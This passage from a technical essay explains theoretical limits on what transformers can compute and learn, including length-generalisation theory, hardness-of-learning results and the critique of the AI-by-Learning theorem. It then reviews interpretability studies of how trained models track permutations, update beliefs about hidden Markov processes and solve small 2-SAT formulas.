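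Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealised learner. For each context length n, this learner picks a transformer that is right on every input of up to n/2 tokens and is close to the simplest one that is. The measure of complexity covers layers, heads, precision and weight sizes, and adds a penalty for attention based on distance alone. If a C-RASP program computes the target, the chosen transformers are right on all inputs up to length n from some n onwards. This holds because a limit on complexity leaves only finitely many distinct algorithms, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length. Once the training inputs are long enough to reveal a mistake in every wrong algorithm, only correct ones remain.

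Copying arbitrary strings and adding long numbers provably fall outside the guarantee. A program can carry only a fixed number of counts, plus a few neighbouring letters, from the first half of a string to the second. Ten counts of up to 1,000 hold about 100 bits, which is too few to copy a string of 1,000 random bits.

Huang and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, the kind that a fixed, finite memory can recognise. Training inputs had up to 50 tokens, and test inputs had 101 to 150. The transformers generalised on the 13 languages for which the researchers had found C-RASP programs and failed on the four for which they had proved that none exists. Results on the algorithmic tasks also matched the theory. All these tasks are in TC0, so the circuit bounds predict no difference between them, as *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?*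 (2025) also points out. The evidence comes from small networks that each learned one task, with learned position encodings or none, whereas many current language models encode positions differently.

### What researchers revised in 2026

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that determines whether any given regular language is in C-RASP. The answer can depend on small details. Transformers generalised very differently on two of the paper's examples, the set of strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa and the set built from ab and aabb.

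We can see why by treating each a as a step up and each b as a step down. With ab and bbaa, every trip below the starting level reaches depth two exactly once, so a program can check at each return to the starting level that the number of these trips equals the number of visits to depth two. With ab and aabb, a trip above the starting level may reach height two once or not at all. A forbidden trip that reaches height two twice can then pass this kind of check, because an earlier trip that never reached it keeps the two counts equal.

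Huang and colleagues' guarantee doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that no computable formula can give a sufficient length for all C-RASP programs of a given size, even if counts are nested only two deep. They show that a program can be written to accept only strings whose letter counts solve a chosen equation. The smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 in positive whole numbers, for example, has x = 1,766,319,049, so a learner that sees only strings of up to a billion letters can't distinguish the program for this equation from one that rejects everything. A computable bound on the length would let us decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution, and Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do that.

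This limit applies to guarantees that cover every program, and ordinary tasks may need only short strings. The limit also depends on precision. For transformers with a fixed number of bits per number, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that strings whose length is exponential in the program's size are always enough and sometimes necessary. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) therefore treats C-RASP as too broad a target and derives bounds for fixed-precision models with many layers.

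Bounded parity caused another problem for the theory. If a string may contain at most 50 a's, a C-RASP program can test whether their number is even by listing the even numbers from 0 to 50. The theory therefore predicts that transformers will generalise, but in experiments they don't. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, resolve the conflict by considering the length of the program. Doubling the limit on a's roughly doubles the list. By contrast, a program that tests for more than 50 a's needs only one comparison, and doubling the threshold adds one binary digit.

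Zetzsche and colleagues prove that the number of training examples needed is at most exponential in the program's length. Under this bound, bounded parity may need exponentially many examples as the limit rises, while the threshold test needs at most polynomially many. Their experimental results are consistent with this, with near-perfect generalisation on the threshold test and failure on parity. But an upper bound can't prove that parity needs so many examples, and their learner tries every program instead of following gradients. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) also relies on an idealised learner, for an extended language called C*-RASP. A short C-RASP program is therefore good evidence that a small transformer can learn an algorithm that works on longer inputs, but no theorem shows that gradient descent will find it.

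### Hardness proofs for learning in general

Computer scientists have also proved that some learning problems are hard for networks of other designs, and even for every efficient learner. In an early proof from 1988, Blum and Rivest considered a network with two hidden units and one output unit, each of which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is high enough. They showed that deciding whether any weights make this network fit a given list of examples is NP-complete.

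Their proof translates another NP-complete problem into a training problem. Suppose the party organiser has a list of groups and wants to divide her guests between two rooms so that no listed group ends up entirely in one room. The network gets one input per guest. The training examples label the empty input and each listed group "yes", and each guest alone "no". Suppose the network's output is "yes" only when both hidden units output 1. For each guest alone, at least one hidden unit must then output 0, and the organiser can send the guest to that unit's room. If a whole group ended up in one room, that room's unit would output 1 for the empty input but 0 for each member alone. Since the unit only adds up weights, it would then also output 0 for the group, contradicting the group's "yes" label. Any weights that fit the examples therefore give a valid division, and any valid division also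 gives weights that fit. Blum and Rivest add examples to cover other kinds of output unit.

This theorem assumes worst-case examples and a learner that must use exactly this network. A network with one hidden unit per guest fits the same examples easily. Developers train networks with far more units than the minimum needed, so the theorem is weak evidence about whether they can fit their data.

Statistical-query bounds require weaker assumptions about the data. They apply to learners that see only averages over the examples, with a small error in each average, which is roughly what gradient descent gets from large batches. In the earlier example, the learner had to find the parity of 50 secret positions among 100 random bits. There are about 10^29 possible sets of positions, and the parities of different sets are uncorrelated. An average with an error of 0.001, about what a million examples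 provide, can therefore detect at most a million of these sets. The learner needs around 10^23 such averages to find the right one. This limit doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

A computer can solve the problem quickly by elimination, as in school algebra, because each example is an equation about which positions count. It needs a little over 100 examples. Abbe and Sandon also showed in 2020 that training on single examples with precise gradients can escape the limit, because a specially designed network can then imitate any efficient learning algorithm, though ordinary networks are not designed that way. The secret positions also become easy to find if the training data include the running parity after every bit, since it changes only at positions that count.

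Cryptographic results apply to every efficient learner, regardless of its method or the form of its answer. Kearns and Valiant proved in 1989 that some functions in TC0 are hard to learn if standard ciphers are secure. With a public-key cipher, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore make her own training data by encrypting random bits and labelling each ciphertext with the bit inside. A learner that used this data to predict the bits in new ciphertexts would break the cipher, even though a small circuit containing the key can compute those bits.

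| Result | Data | Learner | Unproven assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a three-unit network | Worst-case examples | Any polynomial-time method that must use that network | P ≠ NP |
| Statistical queries | Random bits, secret positions | Any method that sees only approximate averages | None |
| Cryptographic hardness | Random encrypted bits, secret key | Any polynomial-time method | The cipher is secure |

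All three results use data built to hide a pattern or make it difficult to fit. They therefore don't rule out that a model has learned an algorithm for the kind of data it trained on, even if the general learning problem is hard.

### The AI-by-Learning theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. They conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

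They define a problem called AI-by-Learning, which Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, sets out before criticising it. The learner can draw samples from a distribution D of situations and human behaviours, and it also receives a maximum program length K. It has to find a program A, no longer than K, that satisfies

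Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation of size n, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in s. A random guess succeeds at the rate |B_s| / |B|, and the program has to beat that rate by a margin ε(n). If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, it only has to do slightly better than 1%. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The learner may also fail on most of its attempts, provided that its chance of success shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

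The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which follows from work by Hirahara on the hardness of learning programs. The input is a way of sampling strings with yes-or-no labels, together with a length k. It comes with a promise that one of two things is true. Either an efficient program of length at most k predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which. The reduction works as follows:

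1. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the only human-like behaviour out of two.
2. Run the supposed AI-by-Learning method on the samples, with K = k.
3. Test the resulting program on new samples, and repeat the process enough times to allow for failed attempts.
4. If some program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. If none does, no perfect program exists.

A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is believed to be impossible.

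Guerzhoy objects that the definition and the proof use D differently. In the definition, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In step 1 of the proof, it is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, and nothing shows that human behaviour resembles it. A method that learns human behaviour could therefore fail on those samples without contradiction. If D may be any distribution, the proof works, but AI-by-Learning is then the problem of learning arbitrary functions from examples, which theorists have known to be hard since the 1980s. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language and literature, similarly qualified the theorem, reporting that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

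Guerzhoy also argues that the proof would keep the same mathematical structure if human behaviour were replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It would then show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, but Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a network to do it in 2012. A defender of the theorem could reply that ImageNet is finite, while the theorem concerns situations of growing size. That reply would also weaken the theorem's application to people, because they meet only situations of limited size.

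One possible repair to the proof is to argue that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so human behaviour includes examples as hard as those in Perfect-vs-Chance. Guerzhoy answers that working memory is limited and people often use pen and paper. If the data include what they write down, the learning problem may become much easier. If the data leave it out, the problem may be hard for an uninteresting reason, as when someone encrypts a message with a random pad that the learner never sees. He adds that a learner's built-in biases matter. Some network designs suit natural images, for example, and a proof would have to rule out a design that suits human behaviour equally well. He doesn't claim that such a design exists or that learning human-level intelligence is feasible.

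Guerzhoy's central objection is correct. A reduction proves hardness only for a problem that includes the instances it produces, and van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that human behaviour includes them. Kube's objection to the hardness proof for visual search had the same form. The theorem does rule out the argument that, because human cognition is computable, a learner with enough examples can acquire it efficiently. That argument leaves out the restriction on D that would make learning feasible. Parameterised complexity provides a way to look for such a restriction, but nobody can yet describe human behaviour mathematically with enough precision to use it.

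For the AI systems of 2026, the theorem implies only that their training methods cannot succeed on every learnable distribution, unless widely held conjectures are false. It doesn't predict their performance on any particular task. Ordinary language models meet the definition's low standard for one kind of human behaviour, because they predict the next word of a text correctly far more often than a random choice from 50,000 words would. This success doesn't refute the theorem or show that the models have human-level cognition. To find out whether a model has a particular human capacity, a researcher has to define that capacity and test for it.

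### Moving the difficulty from the model to its training

Suppose the pizza researcher accepts that no fast procedure finds the best combination on every menu. She now says that her model uses a good set of shortcuts, which training discovered. Rich and colleagues examined the corresponding claim about evolution and minds. They state the task that evolution would have to perform as a computational problem:

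- Input: a set of situations, the way an agent perceives them, a score for each action in each situation, a class of possible cognitive architectures, a minimum average score, and a maximum cost.
- Output: an architecture from the class that reaches the minimum score within the cost.

This problem is provably NP-hard when the architectures are toolboxes of simple heuristics, collections of specialised modules, or agents that make the best use of limited resources, even if the architecture only has to be good enough. It is easy to supply an agent that picks the best action by searching through all the possibilities, because one short program does this in every environment. But the difficulty then moves from finding the agent to running it, because that program is far too slow to run.

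Rich and colleagues argue that randomised search faces essentially the same limits as any other efficient computation, so evolution is not exempt for being random and having no goal. Their argument applies to training with little change. The situations become training inputs, the scores become the training objective, and the class of architectures becomes the set of networks that answer quickly. Unless randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in NP, no efficient training method finds good shortcuts for every combination of inputs and objective that has them. Saying that training found the shortcuts therefore does not fully explain how a model copes with an intractable task.

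Like the AI-by-Learning theorem, this result allows arbitrary situations and scores. Rich and colleagues suspect that the real world is "friendly", meaning that agents tend to face tasks they can solve. Training data may be friendly in the same way, but a researcher who relies on this should explain why. For example, the data might consist of menus on which few toppings clash.

Researchers can also examine trained networks more easily than evolved minds. The general difficulty of finding shortcuts is no evidence against experiments showing that a model's shortcuts work on ordinary menus. But it undermines the inference that a model must have the best feasible shortcuts because its training rewarded good pizzas. Researchers can test that inference by retraining the model from several random starting points. If the runs produce different shortcuts that score differently on new menus, at least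 some of them did not find the best.

Rich and colleagues suspect that evolution only prepared minds to configure their own strategies as they go. A language model could do something similar if training gave it a general search procedure that it ran in its chain of thought. Training would then have less to find, but the model would need more computation for each menu. The researcher could look for this by measuring how many tokens the model writes and how often it is right as she adds toppings that clash.

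## Using the limits to propose and test mechanisms

A limit can rule out some of the algorithms that a network might be using for a task. Researchers can then work out what each remaining algorithm would look like inside the network and check a trained model for it. They have done this with transformers that track rearrangements, forecast a random process, or decide whether logical formulas are satisfiable.

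### Four ways to track the cups

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied transformers that read a list of rearrangements and predict the order of the objects after each one. Any rearrangement is allowed, so there are 6 possibilities for three objects and 120 for five. Before looking inside any model, Li and colleagues described four algorithms it might use.

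The sequential algorithm applies one more rearrangement in each layer, so a list of 100 rearrangements takes 99 layers. The parallel algorithm finishes in a fixed number of layers, however long the list is. A parallel algorithm of this kind exists for three cups, but not for five unless TC0 = NC1.

The associative algorithm combines neighbouring items in pairs and then combines the results, like the circuit for five cups. This works because grouping doesn't affect the result. Suppose four items swap the cups at positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 4 and 5. The model can work out the effect of the first pair of swaps and the effect of the second pair at the same time, and then chain the two:

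| Cup starts at | First pair sends it to | Second pair then sends it to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |

The order ABCDE becomes BCDEA, which is also what the four swaps produce one at a time.

A transformer can do this at every position at once. After one layer, each position holds the combined effect of the latest 2 items, and each further layer doubles that number, so seven layers cover a list of 100. At the hundredth position, the sixth layer has combined items 37 to 100, and the seventh combines these with the result from position 36, which covers all the earlier items. Working in pairs reduces the depth of the computation but not the amount of work. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes a deep network that combines k items along a balanced tree, using only about log₂ k layers but still performing k − 1 compositions.

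The parity-associative algorithm works in two steps. It first finds the parity of the whole list, which is whether the rearrangements together amount to an odd or even number of swaps. A fixed number of layers can do this by counting the rearrangements that are odd. The algorithm then uses pairwise combination to find whatever else it needs to determine the order. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for solving the task this way.

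### What each algorithm would look like inside a model

Li and colleagues distinguished the algorithms with two techniques. In prefix patching, they ran a model on a list and then on a copy with a different first item, which changed the final answer. During the second run, they replaced the activity at the first few positions of one layer with the activity from the original run. If this restored the original answer, those positions still carried the information about the first item that the model used later. They also trained linear probes on each layer's activity to read the current order or its parity.

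| Algorithm | Layers for 100 items | Positions to restore | What the probes should read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 99 | One more after each layer | The order at one more position after each layer |
| Parallel | A fixed number | Only the first, until the model has computed the answer | The order at every position, from one layer onwards |
| Associative | 7 | About twice as many after each layer | The order at twice as many positions after each layer |
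| Parity-associative | 7, plus a few for the parity | Depends on the parity of the changed item | The parity everywhere early on, then the order as in the associative algorithm |

The last algorithm has the most distinctive patching pattern. If the replacement for the first item has the same parity as the original, the number of positions to restore should grow as in the associative algorithm. If it has the opposite parity, restoring a short prefix after the parity layers should recover everything about the original order except its parity, which would still come from the altered list.

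The main model in the study was Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million weights and 12 layers. At one item per layer, it could use the sequential algorithm for only about a dozen items. The parallel algorithm was a plausible candidate for three cups but much less plausible for five, although the theorem about five cups doesn't rule it out for lists of exactly 100 items.

### What the trained models did

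Li and colleagues generated a million different lists of 100 items, for both three and five objects. They trained the models on 90% of the lists and kept the rest for analysis. Most experiments started from a Pythia model already trained to predict ordinary text, but they also trained models from scratch, models of other sizes, and GPT-2 models.

Some of the models that learned the task matched the associative algorithm in both patching and probing, and the rest matched the parity-associative algorithm. None showed the sequential or fully parallel pattern.

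Other measurements were consistent with this division. Some attention heads in the early layers of the parity-associative models gave most of their weight to odd items. In one model for three cups, a head did this at 90% of the list lengths tested, while the highest figure for any head in an associative model was about 6%. Around the second layer of the parity-associative models, a probe gave the correct order of three cups a probability of about one third, as expected if the activity reveals only the parity, because each parity leaves three possible orders.

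Which algorithm a model learned depended partly on chance, since changing only the order of the training data could switch it. GPT-2 models divided roughly evenly between the two. Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm if they had already learned to predict text, and towards the parity-associative one if not. Model size made little difference. The researchers could also steer the choice through earlier training. Models that first learned to predict only the parity went on to use the parity-associative algorithm, while those that first learned to predict tokens in artificial documents with a simple topic structure always used the associative one.

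Accuracy was almost perfect up to a length close to that of the training lists, then fell steeply. In the associative models, accuracy on the order and on the parity fell below 98% at the same length. In the parity-associative models, accuracy on the order fell first, and these models generally failed on shorter lists than the associative ones. The learnability results in the previous section offer a better explanation for the cutoff than the number of layers does. No C-RASP program tracks even two cups, so the theory gives no reason to expect any of these solutions to extend beyond the training lengths. The number of layers isn't an obvious limit, because twelve doublings would cover 4,096 items if each took one layer.

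### The shallow solution that training did not find

Li and colleagues describe a constant-depth solution for three cups, which uses the parity after each item as a sign in a count modulo 3. They used it to work out what pattern a model running the parallel algorithm should show. But the models combined items in pairs for three cups, as they did for five. The parity-associative models learned the first half of the constant-depth solution, computing parity, and then combined items in pairs for the rest.

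Circuit theory predicts a difference between tracking three cups and tracking five, but the trained models showed none. Three-cup tracking is in TC0, so a constant-depth method exists for it, yet no model in the study used that method. This doesn't contradict the theory, because a limit only excludes algorithms. It doesn't determine which of the others training will find, and the shallowest isn't necessarily the easiest to learn.

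Smaller transformers often learn a less complete solution than Li and colleagues' models did. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained four-layer transformers from scratch on several families of rearrangements. These models gave exact answers for a short prefix of the list. After that, many tracked only what can be determined without knowing the order of the items in the list, which for three or five cups is the parity.

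The theory predicts how often such a model is right without fitting any parameters to the data. For three cups, the parity leaves three equally likely orders, so the model should be right a third of the time. For five cups it leaves 60, so the model should be right 1.67% of the time. At positions 17 to 100, when the models had the parity right, they had the order right 33.3% of the time for three cups and 1.65% for five. Zhang and Li also tested lists that contained only the 60 even rearrangements of five cups, where the parity is always even and so carries no information. Accuracy past the exact prefix was then no better than chance.

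Shuffling the earlier items hardly changed these models' predictions beyond the exact prefix, which supports the explanation more directly. Longer training helped little. After five million training updates, one model for four cups still had accuracy above 75% for only the first nine items. Tracking the parity after a short exact start is therefore a fifth candidate, which a researcher would miss by considering only algorithms that solve the whole task.

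Other evidence makes it doubtful that a transformer which combines items in pairs has learned one general rule for doing so. A single rule would apply to lists of every length, so practice on short lists should help with longer ones. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured this with a sharing factor:

κ = (examples needed to learn each length separately, added up) / (examples needed to learn all the lengths together)

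A value well above 1 means that what the model learns at one length helps it at other lengths. On addition modulo 5, a six-layer transformer had values of about 1 or below in every training format. With a written chain of thought the value was 0.28, so learning all the lengths together took more than three times as many examples as learning them separately. Recurrent networks had values far above 1 when they received the running total after each token.

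Ebrahimi and colleagues measured the resources needed for learning and did not look for the associative algorithm inside their models. Their result is still a reason to be careful with the word "algorithm", because a model can combine items in a tree-like pattern and still have learned partly separate ways of doing so for lists of 20 and 30 items.

Ebrahimi and colleagues' data also help to explain how Li and colleagues' models learned parity over 100 items, even though parity is so hard for transformers to learn. Li and colleagues trained their models to give the current order after every item. When Ebrahimi and colleagues gave a transformer only the final answer, it failed to learn the parity of 20 bits even with the largest training set. It learned from about 2,000 sequences of up to 20 bits when they gave it the correct parity after every bit.

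### Updating beliefs in parallel

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) lists belief updating and pairwise combination among the strategies transformers use to compensate for their difficulty in carrying a state forward. The standard test case for belief updating is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. The best possible forecast of its tokens requires the belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Each exact update takes little computation, but it starts from the result of the one before, and a transformer layer processes all positions at once.

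A process known as Mess3 has three hidden states, A, B and C, and three tokens, a, b and c. At each step it moves to each of the other two states with probability x, and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits the matching token with probability α, and each of the other two with probability (1 − α)/2. If b(i) is the current belief in state i, the updated belief in state j after a token z is proportional to

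P(z | j) × Σᵢ b(i) × P(i → j).

A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that Mess3 can produce form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller versions of itself. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict Mess3's tokens and looked for this fractal in its final layer. A linear regression from the layer's 64 numbers to the correct belief states reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce fractals from arbitrary data.

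In Mess3, the next-token probabilities and the belief state determine each other, so the process cannot show that the model represents more than its next prediction. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities. The distances between belief states in the transformer's activity closely matched those between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), and matched those between the next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The transformer represented the belief states across several layers, and the final layer alone did not contain them all.

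These results establish that a transformer can represent the outcome of a recursive calculation, but not how it gets there without recursion. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, answered this for transformers with a single layer. Attention in such a model can only add up vectors from the current and earlier positions, and each of those vectors depends on one token and its position. Piotrowski and colleagues asked what the best belief update would be under this constraint. Their answer starts from π, the belief before any tokens, and adds a separate correction for each token:

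r_d = π + Σₛ [P(state at d | token at s) − π], for s from 1 to d.

In Mess3, a token's correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x with each step into the past. With x = 0.15, 55% of the original correction remains after one step, 30% after two, and 0.3% after ten.

The difference from exact updating is easiest to see when the same token repeats. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the belief in state A develops as follows:

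| Tokens so far | Exact update | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| a | 60% | 60% |
| a a | 73% | 75% |
| a a a | 79% | 83% |
| A long run of a's | 82% | 93% |

The sum is too high because each token counts in full, even when earlier tokens have already made state A likely. With α = 0.8, a long run of a's would bring the sum to 137%, which can't be a probability. If attention computes this sum, a later component has to correct it, and in a one-layer transformer that can only be the feed-forward network.

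The equation also predicts the shape of the activity between attention and the feed-forward network. Each new token shrinks the previous pattern of points to 55% of its size and shifts it towards one corner of the triangle. Since there are three possible tokens, the result is three overlapping copies of the earlier pattern, each containing three smaller copies. This fractal looks different from the fractal of exact beliefs.

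Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate one-layer transformer for each combination of x and α, and recorded its activity on every possible sequence of up to ten tokens. They found the following:

- Attention depended almost entirely on how far back a token was, and fell by close to the predicted factor with each step.
- The vectors that attention added up pointed towards the three corners of the triangle, with one direction for each token.
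- The activity after attention formed the predicted fractal, most closely when α was between 0.2 and 0.6. Outside this range the shape was similar but the deviations grew.
- The activity after the feed-forward network formed the fractal of exact beliefs.

Piotrowski and colleagues don't know why the input vectors at the first two positions pointed in the opposite direction from the one predicted. They also have no mathematical description of how the feed-forward network warps one fractal into the other.

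Piotrowski and colleagues' most informative test was of a prediction that could easily have failed, about how many attention heads the model needs. If x is above 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, and the process changes state so often that evidence for state A one step ago is evidence against state A now. The correction for a token should therefore change sign with each step into the past, but attention weights cannot be negative. Because of this limit, they predicted that one head would not be enough and that two would be. At x = 0.5, the one-head model represented the beliefs incompletely and forecast worse. In the two-head model, the heads added vectors in opposite directions and together produced the alternating pattern.

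Accurate predictions alone do not reveal how a model computes them. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports a transformer with 2.68 million weights whose uncertainty about a hidden Markov model differed from the exact value by less than 0.0001 bits on average, for sequences up to the training length of 20 tokens. This result is compatible with any method whose errors are small over 20 steps.

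The sum of corrections works for Mess3 partly because old tokens soon stop mattering. In other hidden processes, they matter indefinitely. One example is shuffling five cups from a known starting order. This process has 120 states, one for each order of the cups, and each token is a rearrangement, so the belief state always assigns probability 1 to a single order. Exact updating for hidden Markov models in general is therefore at least as hard as tracking the cups, and a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do it at every length unless TC0 = NC1. Anyone who claims that a transformer updates its beliefs optimally has to specify the family of processes for which it does so.

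### A network that solves small formulas

A 2-SAT formula is a logical formula in which every clause has two variables, such as (a or b) and (b or not c). Algorithms solve such formulas quickly by following chains of implications. In this formula, if b is false, then a must be true and c must be false. But a long chain takes many steps to follow, which is difficult for a network with few layers.

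In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables. They generated a million satisfiable and a million unsatisfiable formulas and used 60% of them for training. The network classified 99.76% of the rest correctly.

It did so without following implications. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments of true and false, and the network checks them all at once:

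1. The first layer reads the clauses. At the second variable of each clause, attention collects both variables, so the activity there represents the whole clause.
2. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 neurons in the feed-forward network respond to the assignments that satisfy the formula. Most simply, a neuron becomes active when any assignment in a certain group does.
3. Each of these neurons pushes the output towards "satisfiable", and one strongly active neuron is enough.

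To test this account, Palumbo and colleagues replaced parts of the network with the corresponding parts of their description and counted how often the output changed. Replacing the first layer changed at most about 4% of outputs. They also compared two descriptions of the 34 neurons. In the simple one, each neuron responds to a list of assignments. In the more complicated one, some assignments can also suppress a neuron. The simple description predicted the wrong pattern of active neurons for about 31% of formulas, and the complicated one for about 18%. But replacing the neurons with the simple description changed only 0.3% of outputs, compared with 1.3% for the complicated one. A test based on outputs alone would therefore have favoured the simple description, even though it was worse at predicting the network's internal activity.

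This mechanism uses one neuron per assignment, so it could not solve 2-SAT in general, because each extra variable doubles the number of neurons needed. 512 neurons are enough for nine variables, but 30 variables would need about a billion. Circuit theory supports the broader conclusion that no mechanism could let a fixed-depth transformer solve 2-SAT in general, if TC0 ≠ NL.

NL contains the problems that a machine can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory if it is allowed to guess. One of the hardest is deciding whether a traveller can get from one airport to another on a given list of one-way flights. The machine guesses one flight after another and only has to remember the current airport and how many flights it has taken. This problem translates into 2-SAT:

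- Give each airport a variable, which is true if the traveller can get there.
- For each flight from u to v, add the clause (not u or v).
- Add clauses that make the starting airport true and the destination false.

If a route exists, the clauses force every airport along it to be true, including the destination, so the formula is unsatisfiable. If no route exists, setting the reachable airports to true and the rest to false satisfies every clause. The translation needs almost no computation, so a TC0 circuit for 2-SAT could be used to determine whether a route exists, and therefore to solve every problem in NL. Most theorists doubt that TC0 is that powerful, since NL contains all of NC1.

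Palumbo and colleagues claim only that their network solves formulas of the size they studied, which they say are small enough that checking every assignment is feasible. The 99.76% result is far from enough to show that transformers can solve 2-SAT in general. A researcher could look for the limit of the network's ability by training larger versions on formulas with six, seven and eight variables. If the larger networks use the same mechanism, the number of active neurons should roughly double with each added variable.

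### From a limit to a test

The three studies looked at very different tasks, but a researcher can follow the same steps for other claims about a model:

1. State the function and the inputs, including the largest input size.
2. Find out which algorithms the model has room for at that size, given its layers, heads and neurons.
3. Work out what each remaining algorithm would do to the activity in each layer, and how the output should respond if someone alters that activity.
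4. Choose inputs for which the algorithms predict different results, and test several trained models, since training can produce different algorithms from the same data.
5. Test inputs beyond the training range, where the algorithms should fail in different ways.

The pizza researcher could apply this to a model that recommends toppings in a single forward pass. Suppose her menus have eight toppings, which make 256 combinations. Her model might add up the values of individual toppings and ignore pairs, add toppings greedily one at a time, or compare all the combinations at once, as the 2-SAT network does with assignments. If it ignores pairs, changing a pair's penalty should not affect the answer. If it is greedy, a probe should find a partial pizza that gains toppings from layer to layer. If it compares combinations, she should find neurons that respond to particular combinations, and the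 number of these neurons should grow quickly as she retrains the model on longer menus.

The second step needs the most care, because an algorithm that a theorem rules out in general may still fit in a particular network at a particular size, as the check of all 32 assignments does.

### Where the tests can mislead

Li and colleagues stress that their patching and probing patterns are necessary but not sufficient conditions for an algorithm. Any model that uses the associative algorithm must show the doubling pattern, but so might a model that also does something else, or one that does something the researchers never considered. The pattern also doesn't show how the model combines two rearrangements of five cups. The model could look up the result in something like a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries, or calculate it from a few features of each rearrangement. Li and colleagues suspect that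 the parity-associative models combine rearrangements in a brittle way, possibly by memorisation.

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out another weakness of comparing a model with an ideal predictor. The theory of optimal prediction determines which belief states a well-trained model should distinguish, but it doesn't predict what the model will do on kinds of sequence it never saw in training. Predicting that requires a hypothesis about the mechanism.

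Interventions provide stronger evidence than probes, as with the Sokoban agents that followed an altered plan. But even an intervention confirms a mechanism only for the models and tasks in the experiment. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same mechanisms to follow situations described in text. They took Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text and trained them further on a million lists of rearrangements. This further training may have created the mechanism rather than revealed one that already existed.

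Some of the difficulty carries over to more realistic tasks. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, rewrote the rearrangement task as short programs that change variables and occasionally print their values. Transformers still failed, while linear recurrent networks that can track rearrangements also did well on the code. This result doesn't identify the mechanism that transformers use on the code.

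Ordinary language models now provide direct evidence for belief states. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, without further training. Linear probes recovered the correct belief states with R² values between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. Predictions became much worse when the researchers replaced the part of the activity that represents the belief with an unrelated belief, but stayed about as good as before when they replaced it with the appropriate one.

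The models' forecasts were worse than the probe results suggested they could be. On four representative processes, the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a forecaster that uses only the last 4 to 11 tokens. Balcells and colleagues found that the middle layers often contained enough information for better predictions, so the model seems to lose or fail to use some of what it represents. They chose processes that the models could predict well, and each prompt was 20,000 tokens long and used only two or three different letters. Nobody has yet shown that a model processing a novel or a court transcript updates its beliefs by summing corrections in the way Piotrowski and colleagues found in a single layer.

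## How hard it is to find and check an explanation

A claim about what a model computes usually covers every input in a domain, but experiments like those on belief states test only a sample. Checking the whole domain is a computational problem, and so is searching a network for the parts that produce a behaviour. Complexity theory therefore limits what researchers can establish about a model as well as what the model can compute.

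### Checking every input

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a small network that takes two numbers and outputs one. It has three hidden ReLU units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network's output is close to the larger input for some pairs but not for others. It outputs 3.049 for 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, but 107.9 for 100 and 0, and 0.07 for −5 and −3. A researcher who tested only the first three pairs might wrongly conclude that the network always returns the larger number to within about 0.2.

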